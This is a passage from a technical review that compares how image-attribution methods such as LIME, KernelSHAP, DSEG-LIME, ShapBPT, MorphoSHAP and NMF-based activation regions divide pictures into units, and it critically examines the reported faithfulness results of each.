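On this measure, LIME averaged 14.9% with the grid and 17.4% with SLIC. Pihlgren and Främling faded the edges of the hidden areas differently in these two cases, but the grid still scored only 15.0% with the same fading as SLIC. With SLIC, KernelSHAP's scoring rule gave 17.5% and RISE's gave 18.0%.

The number of model runs mattered far more than either choice, so better superpixels won't make up for using 50 runs instead of 400. LIME averaged 6.8 with 50 random coalitions and 24.1 with 400.

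This is the best evidence that superpixels beat squares on photographs, because the two were compared with similar numbers of units. The numbers may not have been identical, since SLIC can return fewer superpixels than requested, as it did for the astronaut. The comparison also covered only convolutional networks from 2012 to 2015 (AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50). Squares may do better with vision transformers, which can cleanly drop the units being hidden only if those units follow the token grid.

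Blücher and colleagues found that shape mattered much less when they hid random units and measured how well the network still recognised the photograph. They compared squares, two versions of SLIC and the outlines from an object-finding network, with about 75 units each. Shape changed the result by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.07 for the number of units and 0.19 for the masking value. The two findings concern different things and don't conflict, because hiding two kinds of unit can disturb a network equally even if one kind separates the dog from the lawn more cleanly.

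Pihlgren and Främling did not run a user study because they had too many combinations to test. They also warn that nobody knows whether a higher score means an attribution is more useful to people. How people rate superpixels is a separate question.

### Scanned documents

A page of text is a harder case for superpixels because its colours are mostly those of ink and paper, and its meaning lies in words, columns and tables. Telnoff and colleagues tested LIME on RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 greyscale scans in 16 categories. They trained a ResNet-50 on the full training set and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, three categories that it often confused. They divided the pages using Quickshift, SLIC, a 4 by 4 grid and the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text, and they masked regions in black.

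| Input units | Stability | Fit ($R^2$) | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |

Stability is the average rank correlation between repeated runs of LIME on the same page, and 1 means that the units come out in the same order every time. Fit measures how closely LIME's weighted sum reproduces the network's outputs. Higher is better everywhere except in the deletion column. (The paper's discussion gives the grid's deletion score as 0.389, but its results table has 0.126.)

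Text boxes scored best on three of the four measures, and the grid scored best on stability. A good ranking has a low deletion score and a high insertion score, but Quickshift's scores were both low. The network's output was apparently close to zero for most masked pages, whichever parts were hidden. Both tests fill hidden areas with black, so subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score gives roughly the SRG: 0.73 for text boxes, 0.46 for the grid, 0.29 for SLIC, and less than 0.01 for Quickshift, whose ranking was therefore hardly better than a random one.

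At least some of the text boxes' lead probably comes from never turning the whole page black. The boxes cover only the text, so the blank paper between them presumably stayed white in every masked image. In another row of the same results, Telnoff and colleagues kept the same boxes but made the blank paper one more unit that LIME could black out. Insertion fell from 0.764 to 0.179, and deletion rose from 0.031 to 0.359.

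Many documents in RVL-CDIP carry a printed identification code specific to their category. Earlier studies cited by Telnoff and colleagues found that networks often rely on these codes as a shortcut, and that accuracy drops sharply when the codes are covered. An engineer would want the attribution to reveal this reliance.

Telnoff and colleagues checked 60 documents by hand. With text boxes as the units, LIME ranked the code first in 15 of them. With SLIC superpixels, the code was among the top five units in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39 and its worst was 71. The page with the worst rank must have had at least 71 superpixels, so 39 may be close to the middle of the list, where a unit with no effect could easily land. They blame SLIC for merging the small code with the paper around it, the same problem as with the watermark on the grass.

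The count of 15 is biased because Telnoff and colleagues selected the cases using text boxes. They don't report how often SLIC ranked the code first and text boxes missed it. Still, the text boxes were probably right in most of these documents, given the earlier evidence that networks rely on the codes. An engineer with only the SLIC heatmaps would probably have missed the shortcut in 10 of them.

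### Fewer regions or better regions?

Telnoff and colleagues attribute the better results to units that match the structure of the page. They count the 4 by 4 grid among these "document-aware" units, but its 16 equal rectangles don't depend on that structure. The grid was the most stable of all, and a simpler explanation for this is that LIME had only 16 scores to estimate.

Their other results support this explanation. They combined the text boxes with grids of increasing fineness, and stability fell each time.

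| Grid added to the text boxes | Stability | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 4 by 4 | 0.843 | 0.522 |
| 10 by 10 | 0.763 | 0.389 |
| 20 by 10 | 0.688 | 0.304 |
| 30 by 10 | 0.615 | 0.266 |

The text boxes were the same in every row, so the extra units are the obvious cause. Once the page has many units, text boxes plus a grid do about as well as superpixels. Stability was 0.763 with the 10 by 10 grid and 0.792 with SLIC, fit was 0.244 and 0.218, insertion was 0.389 and 0.374, and deletion was 0.084 and 0.089.

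*Beyond Pixels* (2024) has a similar example with a photograph of a gorilla. The paper is mainly about units from a network that finds objects, but it also compares several superpixel algorithms over eight runs of LIME. Watershed was the most stable, which the paper puts down to an overly broad segmentation, with many large segments and a few small ones.

To isolate the effect of the number of units, Rashid and colleagues used the same algorithm, Quickshift, to cut the hyena photograph into 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels. They gave LIME 1,000 runs each time. With 50 superpixels, the heatmap highlighted a clear area. As the number rose, the scores shrank and became more alike, until no area stood out.

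The cause is that LIME's software draws its coalitions by hiding each unit independently with probability one half. With 10 units, about one coalition in 93 hides at most one of them. With 50 units the chance is about $5 \times 10^{-14}$, so in practice LIME's samples never include a lightly masked image, although LIME is supposed to describe the model's behaviour near the original. Nearly every masked image has about half its units hidden. If the network no longer recognises the hyena in any of those, all the outputs are close to zero and the regression has almost no variation to fit.

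To fix this, Rashid and colleagues pick a different probability for each coalition, anywhere between 0 and 1, and then reweight the results to correct for the change. With this method, LIME found the same area in the hyena image with all four numbers of superpixels. On 150 ImageNet photographs, the scores also showed more contrast, and the weighted sum fitted the outputs better on average. The experiment suggests that part of the penalty for having many units comes from the sampling, which an engineer can change. However, higher contrast and a better fit don't prove that the highlighted areas matter more to the network.

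A single unit covering the whole picture would give perfectly stable scores but no information, so having fewer units isn't better in itself. A fair comparison has to match the number of units or show results over a range of numbers. Pihlgren and Främling came close to this for photographs and found a modest advantage for SLIC over squares. No such comparison between SLIC and a plain grid exists for documents, so the grid's better result in Telnoff and colleagues' table can't show that squares suit documents better than superpixels do.

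### Hand-drawn superpixels

Because colour is a poor guide to some objects, automatic superpixels break up a zebra along its stripes and can merge a pale skin lesion with the healthy skin around it. *LIMEcraft* (Hryniewska, Grudzień and Biecek, 2021) lets a person set the boundaries. The user draws around an area or uploads a ready-made outline, and chooses how many units to use inside and outside it. The software then divides each part by k-means and runs LIME as usual. In one of the paper's examples, ordinary LIME had split a skin lesion into only two superpixels and the surrounding skin into many small ones, so the most interesting part of the image got the least detail. With LIMEcraft, the user can divide the lesion more finely than the skin around it.

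Fixed outlines should also make the units less sensitive to noise. Hryniewska and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to 10 images of the handwritten digit 7 and measured how much the attributions changed. They changed less for LIMEcraft than for LIME when the noise was strong, but there was little difference when it was weak. The test was small and used a very simple network, and part of the result follows from the test's design, since the outline of the digit stayed where the user had drawn it.

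In a study with 20 participants, LIMEcraft got higher ratings than LIME on every question, and people especially valued being able to choose their own superpixels. Participants who already knew LIME well rated its automatic boundaries lower than newcomers did. The study asked participants how well the tools worked for them but didn't test whether the attributions were faithful.

LIMEcraft also lets the user edit the outlined area to test whether a property such as its colour affects the prediction. A heatmap made by hiding units can show only that the area matters. When Hryniewska and colleagues changed the colour of a lesion, a classifier switched from "melanocytic nevi", with 55% probability, to a benign keratosis-like lesion, with almost 100%.

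The main risk is that people outline what they expect to matter. Hryniewska and colleagues note that a doctor who overlooks a lesion won't mark it. The rest of the image still gets automatic superpixels, so the attribution still covers an overlooked feature, but that feature can share a large unit with a lot of irrelevant background. A user would likely leave out the identification codes on the scanned documents, for example, because nobody expects a classifier to recognise an invoice by its serial number.

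## Object masks, region hierarchies and geometric shapes

A segmentation network, separate from the classifier being explained, can draw the outlines so that a person doesn't have to. It can outline a zebra as one region, where superpixels would split it along its stripes. Other methods look for meaningful regions without a second network, either by merging pixels into a tree of ever larger regions or by searching the picture for circles, rectangles and other simple shapes.

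### Segment Anything

Most methods of the first kind get their outlines from the Segment Anything Model (SAM), which Meta released in 2023. SAM takes a photograph and a prompt, such as a point on a car door, and returns unlabeled masks for the things the point might refer to, for example the door and the whole car. To segment a whole photograph automatically, SAM's software places a regular grid of points over it, prompts the model at each point, and discards duplicates and unreliable masks.

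The remaining masks still can't serve directly as units for LIME. Some overlap, because the door lies inside the car, and some parts of the photograph have no mask.

SAM 3, released in November 2025, also accepts a short noun phrase and outlines every matching object. An engineer could ask for "wheel" or "printed code" and get units that already have names. As with hand-drawn superpixels, the risk is that someone has to think of the phrase first.

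### DSEG-LIME

*Beyond Pixels* introduced DSEG-LIME, which turns SAM's masks into units for LIME:

1. Run SAM with a grid of 32 by 32 points.
2. Discard every mask smaller than 500 pixels.
3. For each pair of masks, compute how much of one lies inside the other, $|s_1 \cap s_2| / |s_2|$. If the share is above a threshold, $s_2$ becomes a child of $s_1$. This produces a tree, with the car above its doors and windows. The masks at the top of the tree become the units.
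4. Assign any uncovered pixels to the nearest unit.
5. Run LIME as usual.
6. If the user wants more detail, split the most important units into their children and run LIME again.

In one example, the first run highlights an airliner and the second highlights its fuselage. The second run is more informative for a picture of a horse-zebra cross, which the network labels "zebra". The first run highlights the whole animal, and the second highlights the parts with zebra-like markings.

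Steps 2 and 4 make small features hard to find. The watermark in the earlier example covers 400 pixels (20 by 20), so step 2 would discard its mask and leave it inside a larger unit. Step 4 can also add a strip of background to an object's unit.

### Testing the object masks

*Beyond Pixels* tested DSEG-LIME on 100 pictures, three of them computer-generated. It tuned the other segmentation algorithms to produce about as many units as SAM, which averaged 21 per picture. LIME used 256 samples and highlighted up to three units with unusually high scores.

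The two main tests measure output completeness. The preservation check measures how often the network still gives the same label when only the highlighted area is kept. The deletion check measures how often the label changes when that area is removed. The table gives the results for standard LIME, with counts out of 100.

| Network | Deletion, SAM | Deletion, SLIC | Preservation, SAM | Preservation, SLIC | Area highlighted, SAM | Area highlighted, SLIC |
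|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNetB4 | 72 | 39 | 77 | 74 | 17% | 15% |
| ResNet-101 | 56 | 40 | 48 | 42 | 22% | 17% |
| ViT-384 | 82 | 74 | 37 | 27 | 20% | 15% |
| ConvNeXt | 67 | 64 | 46 | 43 | 23% | 19% |

Object masks from SAM beat SLIC on both checks with all four networks, but the lead varies a lot. On the deletion check, it is 33 pictures with EfficientNetB4, which is the paper's main result, and only 3 with ConvNeXt. The highlighted area is always larger with SAM, which makes both checks easier to pass. But area can't explain the whole result, because EfficientNetB4 had the largest lead and the smallest relative difference in area.

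A more likely explanation is that an object mask removes the whole object at once. Three superpixels may cover only the dog's head and part of its back, and the network can still recognise the dog from its legs. This would also explain why preservation on EfficientNetB4 hardly differs, since a few good pieces of a dog are often enough for recognition. Watershed superpixels scored slightly higher than SAM on preservation, 79 against 77, while highlighting only 12% of the picture.

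When DSEG-LIME's optional refinement split the most important objects into parts, the deletion count on EfficientNetB4 fell from 72 to 45, close to SLIC's 39, and the preservation count fell to 63. So the advantage seems to come mainly from keeping the whole object in one unit, and a user who wants finer detail loses most of that advantage.

A third test uses a deletion curve that stops when the label changes, so lower scores are better. On EfficientNetB4, standard LIME scored 1.12 with SAM, worse than its 0.81 with SLIC. With three variants of LIME, SAM scored between 0.44 and 0.50, while SLIC stayed at about 0.81. The choice of variant made little difference to the other two tests, and the paper doesn't explain why it matters so much in this one.

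Replacing each unit with its own mean colour may also have favoured SAM, because this removes most of the detail from an object with several colours but hardly changes a uniform superpixel.

Object masks can also fail completely. For a photograph of a hermit crab on sand, SAM returned the whole picture as one segment, which left no other segments to compare it with. SLIC still divided the picture, so LIME could produce an explanation. *Beyond Pixels* notes that conventional superpixels may work better when finding the meaningful features takes specialist knowledge. It also acknowledges that the model may not use the regions people recognise.

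### Explain Any Concept

In *Explain Any Concept*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2023) use SAM's masks as the players in a Shapley calculation. They call each mask a "concept", although it is only an area of one image.

To make the calculation affordable, they train a small substitute for the classifier, separately for each photograph. Its input is a string $b$ of ones and zeros that records which masks are visible. A small network $h$ turns that string into the features that the classifier would have computed from the masked picture, and the classifier's own final layer, $f_{fc}$, turns those features into label probabilities:

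$$f'(b) = f_{fc}(h(b)).$$

Training updates only $h$ and keeps the final layer fixed, using a sample of masked pictures and the classifier's real outputs for them. The method then estimates Shapley values from 50,000 sampled coalitions without running the classifier again. Sun and colleagues report that the same calculation on the original network took more than 24 hours for one picture.

The scores describe the substitute, so they're only as faithful as the substitute is accurate. Using the final layer also requires the classifier's weights, which rules out models available only through a web service.

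On a ResNet-50 network and ImageNet photographs, Explain Any Concept scored 83.4% on insertion and 23.8% on deletion. LIME with superpixels scored 76.6% and 25.3%. On COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with several objects each, the figures were 83.4% and 16.6%, against 79.0% and 17.3% for LIME. The lead is clear on insertion and small on deletion. (The paper's text names DeepLIFT, a gradient method, as the runner-up on insertion, but its own results put LIME second.)

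It is hard to tell how much of this lead comes from the masks, because the substitute could account for much of it. When Sun and colleagues kept SAM's masks but replaced their substitute with a plain weighted sum like LIME's, insertion fell from 81.8% to 78.1% on ImageNet and from 87.1% to 74.9% on COCO. Those drops are 3.7 and 12.2 points, compared with total leads over LIME of 6.8 and 4.4 points. The full method scored differently in the two experiments, so the drops can't be subtracted from the leads.

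*Beyond Pixels* supports the same conclusion. It tested Explain Any Concept and DSEG-LIME, which both took their masks from SAM, and LIME with SLIC on 50 pictures and a ResNet. Explain Any Concept passed the deletion check on 38 pictures, DSEG-LIME on 27 and LIME with SLIC on 18. For preservation, the counts were 35, 20 and 21. Explain Any Concept also highlighted a smaller area than DSEG-LIME, 11% of the picture compared with 25%, but it took 327 seconds per picture compared with 8. How a method uses SAM's masks can matter as much as having them, at least when one method uses 256 samples and the other 50,000.

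### Owen values

DSEG-LIME uses its tree only to decide which units to show. A tree can also determine how to divide credit among the units, through a variant of the Shapley value that the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. Owen designed it for players who negotiate in unions, so it divides the payoff first among the unions and then among the members of each.

The earlier example of a model that outputs 1 only when parts a, b and c are all visible shows the difference. The Shapley value, which averages over all six orders, gives each part 1/3. Now suppose a and b form a group. The Owen value averages only over orders that keep the group together:

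| Order of arrival | Part that completes the set |
|---|---|
| a, b, c | c |
| b, a, c | c |
| c, a, b | b |
| c, b, a | a |

Part c gets 1/2, and a and b get 1/4 each. Merging a and b into one unit also gave c 1/2, but the Owen value still scores a and b separately. The scores satisfy additive completeness, as Shapley values do. They also depend on the grouping, so two people who use the same units, model and masking value can get different attributions from different trees.

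For a unit $i$ in group $G_k$, with $K$ groups in all, the formula applies the Shapley average twice:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T} \frac{1}{K\binom{K-1}{|T|}} \sum_{S} \frac{1}{|G_k|\binom{|G_k|-1}{|S|}} \bigl[v(T \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup S)\bigr].$$

Here $T$ runs over all combinations of the other groups, each entirely visible or entirely hidden, and $S$ runs over all subsets of the other units in $i$'s group.

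The main practical benefit is that the calculation needs fewer model runs, because it skips every coalition that shows only part of another group. In *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026) give an example of 50 units split into two groups, each with five subgroups of five units. The grouping reduces the number of model runs from about $10^{15}$ to about $2^{2+5+5} = 4{,}096$.

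### ShapBPT

The most widely used Owen method for images is the partition explainer in the SHAP software package. It halves the picture along its longer side, then keeps halving the pieces, down to single pixels if the computing budget allows. This produces a tree of rectangles that, like the cells of a grid, don't depend on what is in the picture. Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2026), in *ShapBPT*, replace the tree of rectangles with a binary partition tree, a structure that engineers originally developed for describing images at several scales.

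The algorithm builds this tree from the bottom up. Every pixel starts as its own region, and at each step the algorithm merges the two neighbouring regions with the smallest value of

$$\text{colour range}^2 \times \text{area} \times \sqrt{\text{perimeter}},$$

where all three quantities refer to the merged region. The first factor keeps differently coloured regions apart, the second stops one region from swallowing everything early on, and the third favours compact shapes. A picture with $n$ pixels takes $n - 1$ merges, and the last one produces the whole picture.

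ShapBPT then works from the top down. Suppose the first split of the dog photograph separates the dog from the grass. The dog's score is the average of what it adds with the grass hidden, 0.8, and with the grass visible, 0.9, which gives 0.85. The grass gets 0.05. The next split divides the dog into head and body. The head's score is the average of what it adds in four cases, with the body and the grass each hidden or visible. It adds 0.5, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6, which gives 0.55. The body gets 0.30, and the two scores add up to the dog's 0.85.

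A region at depth $d$ has $d$ neighbours in the tree, each of which can be hidden or visible, so there are $2^d$ situations to test. A fully developed tree also has $2^d$ regions at that depth, so the total number of runs grows like $4^d$, from about 1,000 at five levels to about a million at ten. A tree that isolates the dog in three cuts therefore needs far fewer runs than one that takes eight, which is the main argument for following colours.

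To limit the number of model runs, ShapBPT develops only part of the tree, repeatedly splitting the region with the highest total score until it has used up its budget. This is an advantage over a fixed set of superpixels, because a region that turns out to matter can still be divided. But if effects inside a region cancel, as with the watermark and the grass, its total is small and it may never be split, which can also happen in DSEG-LIME's refinement step.

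Rashid and colleagues report that their tree reaches a good attribution with fewer runs than the tree of rectangles. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) later compared the two kinds of tree on five image datasets, averaging over three networks.

| Images | Deletion, rectangles | Deletion, colour tree | Insertion, rectangles | Insertion, colour tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 0.280 | 0.175 | 0.847 | 0.792 |
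| Galaxies | 0.083 | 0.074 | 0.843 | 0.811 |
| Satellite images | 0.384 | 0.330 | 0.683 | 0.633 |
| Birds | 0.280 | 0.292 | 0.889 | 0.907 |
| Tissue cells | 0.143 | 0.139 | 0.552 | 0.452 |

The colour tree usually did better than rectangles on deletion and worse on insertion. Its insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.05 higher than that of rectangles on ImageNet, about the same on satellite images and birds, and lower by 0.02 on galaxies and 0.10 on tissue cells. Following colours seems to help a little with ordinary photographs, where objects tend to differ in colour from their surroundings, but it isn't a general improvement.

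### O-Shap

Zhou and colleagues build their tree partly from the model's outputs. An edge detector first divides the picture into small closed regions. The method then runs the model on each region alone, with everything else set to a mean value, and merges neighbouring regions that produce similar outputs. Two parts of a phone can end up together even if one is black and the other silver, as long as the model's outputs for them are similar.

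The aim is a tree with consistent levels, meaning that if the model recognises a dog in a small region, it should also recognise one in every larger region that contains it. Zhou and colleagues point out that a tree of rectangles can't guarantee this, because a larger rectangle may add clutter that stops the model from recognising the dog. Their proof that their own tree does guarantee it assumes that the model's output for a merged region is roughly the average of its outputs for the pieces, which isn't how neural networks behave. In the dog example, the head alone gives 0.5 and the body alone gives 0.2, but together they give 0.8, more than twice the average.

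The merging rule may also be unable to distinguish small fragments. A small fragment on a plain background often produces an output close to zero, whatever it shows. The rule treats two such fragments as similar, even if one belongs to the phone and the other to the table.

Zhou and colleagues also argue that ordinary Shapley values are unsuitable for pixels, because neighbouring pixels are redundant. If a network recognises a phone from any large part of it, no single pixel is necessary, and they conclude that every pixel would score about zero. This objection applies to methods that hide one unit at a time, but not to Shapley values, which average a pixel's effect over every order in which the pixels can be added. Suppose either of two pixels is enough to produce an output of 1. Hiding one of them changes nothing, but the first one added gets the full credit. Each comes first in half the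 orders, so each scores 1/2. A better reason to use Owen values is that they need fewer model runs.

The results mostly concern how well the heatmaps match object outlines. On 50 categories of ImageNet photographs, O-Shap's average overlap with the object masks was 0.34, compared with 0.28 for SHAP and 0.22 for h-SHAP, an earlier hierarchical method. SHAP matched bounding boxes better, scoring 0.61 against O-Shap's 0.47. Neither measure tests faithfulness. The paper lists a test that hides regions and tracks the prediction among its metrics, but leaves it out of the main results table. It compares its tree with rectangles and SLIC using only example heatmaps for six pictures. It is therefore still unclear whether the model-based merging makes attributions more faithful.

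### MorphoSHAP

Prabhakaran and colleagues want units that an engineer can describe in words without a second network. Their method, MorphoSHAP, reports each unit's size and geometry along with its score. An explanation might be that a prediction depends mainly on a large elongated structure and a small circular one.

MorphoSHAP takes its units from the Tree of Shapes, a standard tool in mathematical morphology, the study of shapes in images. At every brightness level in a greyscale image, the algorithm collects the connected areas that are brighter than that level and those that are darker, then fills any holes in them. Any two of the resulting shapes are either separate or nested, so together the shapes form a tree. A bright clock face could be one shape, with the dark numerals as smaller shapes inside it. To limit the number of units, MorphoSHAP drops shapes that overlap too much with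 ones it has already kept.

Each remaining shape gets two labels. The size label has eight levels, from under 1% of the picture to at least half of it. The geometry label can come from fixed rules, which the method applies in this order:

1. If the shape's bounding rectangle is more than 2.5 times as long as it is wide, the shape is elongated.
2. If its circularity is above 0.82, where a perfect circle scores 1, it is a circle.
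3. Otherwise, simplify the outline and count the corners. Three make a triangle, four a rectangle, and five or six a polygon.
4. Anything else is complex.

A small neural network trained on artificial shapes can assign the labels instead. On 493 traffic signs whose true shapes are known, the method found and correctly named the shape in 74% of cases with the network and 57% with the rules. Given these error rates, engineers have reason to treat the words in an explanation with some caution.

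KernelSHAP then scores the shapes, using mid-grey as the masking value. Nesting complicates this step, because a pixel stays visible as long as any shape containing it is visible. If the face of the clock is visible, hiding a numeral inside it changes nothing, so the method can test the numeral alone or the whole face, but never the face without the numeral. A numeral that is essential to the model's prediction may therefore get a low score, with most of the credit going to the face around it.

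MorphoSHAP's labels mean the same thing in every picture, so it can also summarise what a model relies on for a whole class. Arbitrary superpixels don't allow this, because superpixel 12 in one picture is unrelated to superpixel 12 in another. However, the published summaries are unreliable. The paper's text gives rectangles as the most important shape for 46% of street signs, while its table gives 10%.

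### How good are MorphoSHAP's scores?

On ImageNet, MorphoSHAP averaged 0.126 on deletion and 0.876 on insertion over three networks. KernelSHAP with 50 SLIC superpixels scored 0.223 and 0.736. MorphoSHAP also had the best insertion score on four of the five image collections and the best deletion score on three. (Four of the five papers behind the methods in this section also ran user studies, and in each one people preferred the paper's own method.)

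These scores probably overstate the advantage, because the curves appear to advance one unit at a time, whatever its size. Suppose an object fills 30% of a picture, and the model's output falls from 0.9 to 0 in proportion to how much of the object is hidden. One method uses ten units, one of which is the whole object. Another uses 50 equal superpixels, 15 of which cover the object. Both methods rank the object first, so they highlight the same pixels.

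| Units | Deletion | Insertion |
|---|---|---|
| 10, with the object as one unit | 0.045 | 0.855 |
| 50, with the object in 15 pieces | 0.135 | 0.765 |

The first method does better only because it deletes the object in one step out of ten, while the second needs 15 steps out of 50. If the curves were plotted against pixels deleted instead of units deleted, the two would tie. MorphoSHAP does seem to have few units, judging by the running times. Both methods could use up to 1,024 coalitions, but MorphoSHAP took 0.13 seconds per picture and KernelSHAP with superpixels took 0.82. With eight shapes there are only 256 coalitions, so MorphoSHAP probably tried every combination long before it reached the limit.

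The deletion result also varies within the paper. In a separate experiment on 100 ImageNet and 100 satellite pictures, the standard version of MorphoSHAP scored 0.244 on deletion, about twice its scores of 0.126 and 0.116 in the main comparison. Its insertion score hardly changed. The masking value also affected the results in this experiment, as it does for other methods. With black instead of grey, insertion fell from 0.875 to 0.786 and deletion rose to 0.337.

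MorphoSHAP also never masks the leftover background, the pixels that belong to none of its shapes, so they stay visible even when every shape is hidden. If a classifier recognises a cow mainly from grass that no shape covers, the grass can't get a score, and hiding the cow may barely change the output. The scores add up only to the difference between the classifier's output for the full picture and its output for the leftover background alone. When no shape supports the prediction, the software's text output attributes it to the background, although the effect of removing that background was never tested. The blank paper in the scanned documents showed how much the background can matter.

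Prabhakaran and colleagues expect their method to do worse when a model relies on fine texture. Fur or gravel has no single outline at any brightness level, so the Tree of Shapes breaks it into scattered specks. Each speck alone has little effect on the output, even if the model recognises the animal by its fur. Object masks handle this case better because a mask around the whole animal includes its fur. However, the mask's score can't show whether the model used the fur or the animal's shape.

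## Regions taken from a network's own activations

Object masks, colour trees and the Tree of Shapes all divide a picture without using the classifier's internal representations. Another approach groups the places in a picture that the explained network represents similarly. Each resulting unit is called an activation region.

A convolutional network turns a picture, layer by layer, into a small grid with one number per channel at each location. Each channel responds to something the network has learned to detect, such as fur or a curved edge. The numbers from one channel, laid out on the grid, form an activation map. Deep layers often have 256 or 512 channels, which gives far too many maps to use as units. Many of these maps are also active in the same places, so they can be compressed into a few regions.

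### Factorising the activations

Suppose a layer has only four locations and three channels. The responses are (2, 0, 1) at the top left, (4, 0, 2) at the top right, (0, 3, 0) at the bottom left and (0, 1, 0) at the bottom right. The top two locations have the same mix of channels, one at twice the strength of the other. The bottom two share a different mix. With one row per location, the whole table splits into two smaller ones:

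$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\4&0&2\\0&3&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\\0&3\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&0&1\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of the last matrix are the two patterns, (2, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0). The columns of the middle matrix give the strength of each pattern at each location. When put back on the grid, these columns become two heatmaps, (1, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3, 1), which highlight the top and bottom halves of the picture.

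Real activations rarely split exactly. Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) looks for the closest approximation with a chosen number of patterns $k$:

$$\min_{H,\,W}\ \|A - HW\|^2 \quad\text{with every entry of } H \text{ and } W \text{ at least } 0.$$

Here $A$ holds the activations, $H$ the heatmaps and $W$ the patterns. If negative numbers were allowed, one pattern could cancel part of another, and a bright spot in a heatmap might not mean that anything is present there. Excluding them suits convolutional networks because most already set negative responses to zero.

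K-means, the grouping method behind SLIC, is a special case of matrix factorisation in which each location belongs entirely to one pattern. In the example, it would find the same two groups but lose the differences in strength within each group. The 2022 review *Concept Embedding Analysis* describes a comparison of k-means, NMF and principal component analysis (which allows negative numbers) on network activations, in which NMF gave the most interpretable results.

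A heatmap's scale is arbitrary, because doubling the pattern (2, 0, 1) and halving its heatmap gives the same product. Comparing the brightness of two heatmaps therefore requires fixing the scale first.

### Deep Feature Factorization

Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, applied NMF to the deep layers of networks trained to classify photographs. Their method, DFF, can also factorise several photographs together by stacking their rows of activations into one table, so that a pattern marks matching parts across the whole set.

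In a set of photographs of a gymnast, a single pattern covered most of her body. Two patterns separated her midsection from her limbs, three began to separate her arms from her legs, and a fourth marked the beam. The network had been trained only on labels for whole images, not for body parts.

The outlines are rough because the heatmaps start at the low resolution of a deep layer. On photographs of elephants, the overlap with hand-drawn outlines of the whole animal was 65%, or 76% after Collins and colleagues sharpened the heatmap using the edges in the photograph. In pictures of aeroplanes, one pattern consistently fell on the wheels but overlapped poorly with their outlines. The match with object parts was also clearly worse for ResNet-101 than for the VGG networks.

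DFF's heatmaps show which parts of an image the network represents similarly. DFF doesn't use the network's output, so a separate step has to measure whether those parts affect the prediction.

### From heatmaps to scores

Cafagna and colleagues added that step. They explained OFA, a model that captions pictures and answers questions about them, as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the part of the model that processes images, and factorise the activations of its last layer into $k$ patterns. Between 8 and 12 worked well.
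2. Enlarge each heatmap to the size of the photograph by interpolation.
3. Turn each heatmap into a mask by keeping only the locations above a threshold.
4. Add a "leftover" mask for the pixels that no other mask covers.
5. Run KernelSHAP with the masks as units.
6. Multiply each unit's Shapley value by its heatmap, so that the colour is strongest where the pattern is strongest.

The leftover mask in step 4 avoids a weakness of MorphoSHAP, which never hides the background outside its shapes. Ten patterns plus the leftover mask make 11 units, few enough for an exact calculation.

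Step 6 makes the heatmap look more precise than the measurement behind it. KernelSHAP hides or shows each region as a whole, so it doesn't test whether the part where the pattern is strongest matters more than the rest. If the region is a glass and the pattern is strongest at the rim, the rim gets the deepest colour even if the model relied on the stem. The unscaled Shapley values are the actual result, and the shading within a region shows only how strong the activations are.

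For the answer "drinking", the method put most of the glass into a single region, while a grid of 12 squares split it among several. In about 10% of 40 pictures that Cafagna and colleagues inspected, the two kinds of unit gave partly conflicting explanations. For "on a dirty road", the activation regions gave the road a positive score and the person and animals negative ones, but some of the squares had conflicting scores. The comparison relies on examples like these and on human ratings, and neither can establish which heatmap is more faithful.

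### Scoring a whole caption

A classifier gives a number for each label, but a captioning model produces a sentence, so attribution methods usually explain one word at a time, using the model's probability for that word. Cafagna and colleagues object that this requires a separate KernelSHAP calculation for every word and doesn't explain the caption as a whole.

They instead convert each caption into an embedding. If $e$ is the embedding of the caption for the full picture and $e_S$ the embedding of the caption when only the units in $S$ are visible, the payoff is

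$$v(S) = \cos(e, e_S) = \frac{e \cdot e_S}{\|e\|\,\|e_S\|}.$$

This equals 1 when the caption stays the same and falls as its meaning moves away from the original. (The paper calls it a cosine distance, but the formula is a similarity. With a distance, the regions that support the caption would get negative scores.)

Suppose the full caption is "a man drinking wine". Hiding the glass changes it to "a man sitting at a table", whose similarity to the original is 0.6, and hiding the shirt leaves it unchanged. The glass then matters and the shirt doesn't, at least when everything else is visible. But we can't tell from the score which part of the meaning changed, because "a woman drinking wine" might also have a similarity of 0.6. The score also stays the same if hiding a region makes the model less certain without altering the words.

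*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) scores a whole sentence in another way. It holds the original text fixed and measures how much less probable that text becomes when a region is hidden. The log probabilities of the words add up to the log probability of the whole text, so one run per masked picture covers every word. This answers the objection that using word probabilities takes too much computation, and the score also registers small losses of certainty. However, the method requires access to those probabilities, while the embedding method needs only the text.

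The embedding method therefore also suits commercial models. Goldshmidt (2025), in *Attention, Please! PixelSHAP Reveals What Vision-Language Models Actually Focus On*, combined it with object masks to explain answers from GPT-4o and other models. Each test question concerned one object, and with GPT-4o that object got the top score in 61% of cases, whereas picking the most central object would have been right in 37%. The 61% came from covering each object with a box while leaving its neighbours visible. Covering only the object's exact shape gave 58%, and Goldshmidt attributes the difference to silhouettes that still reveal what is missing.

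### Overlaps, sizes and edges

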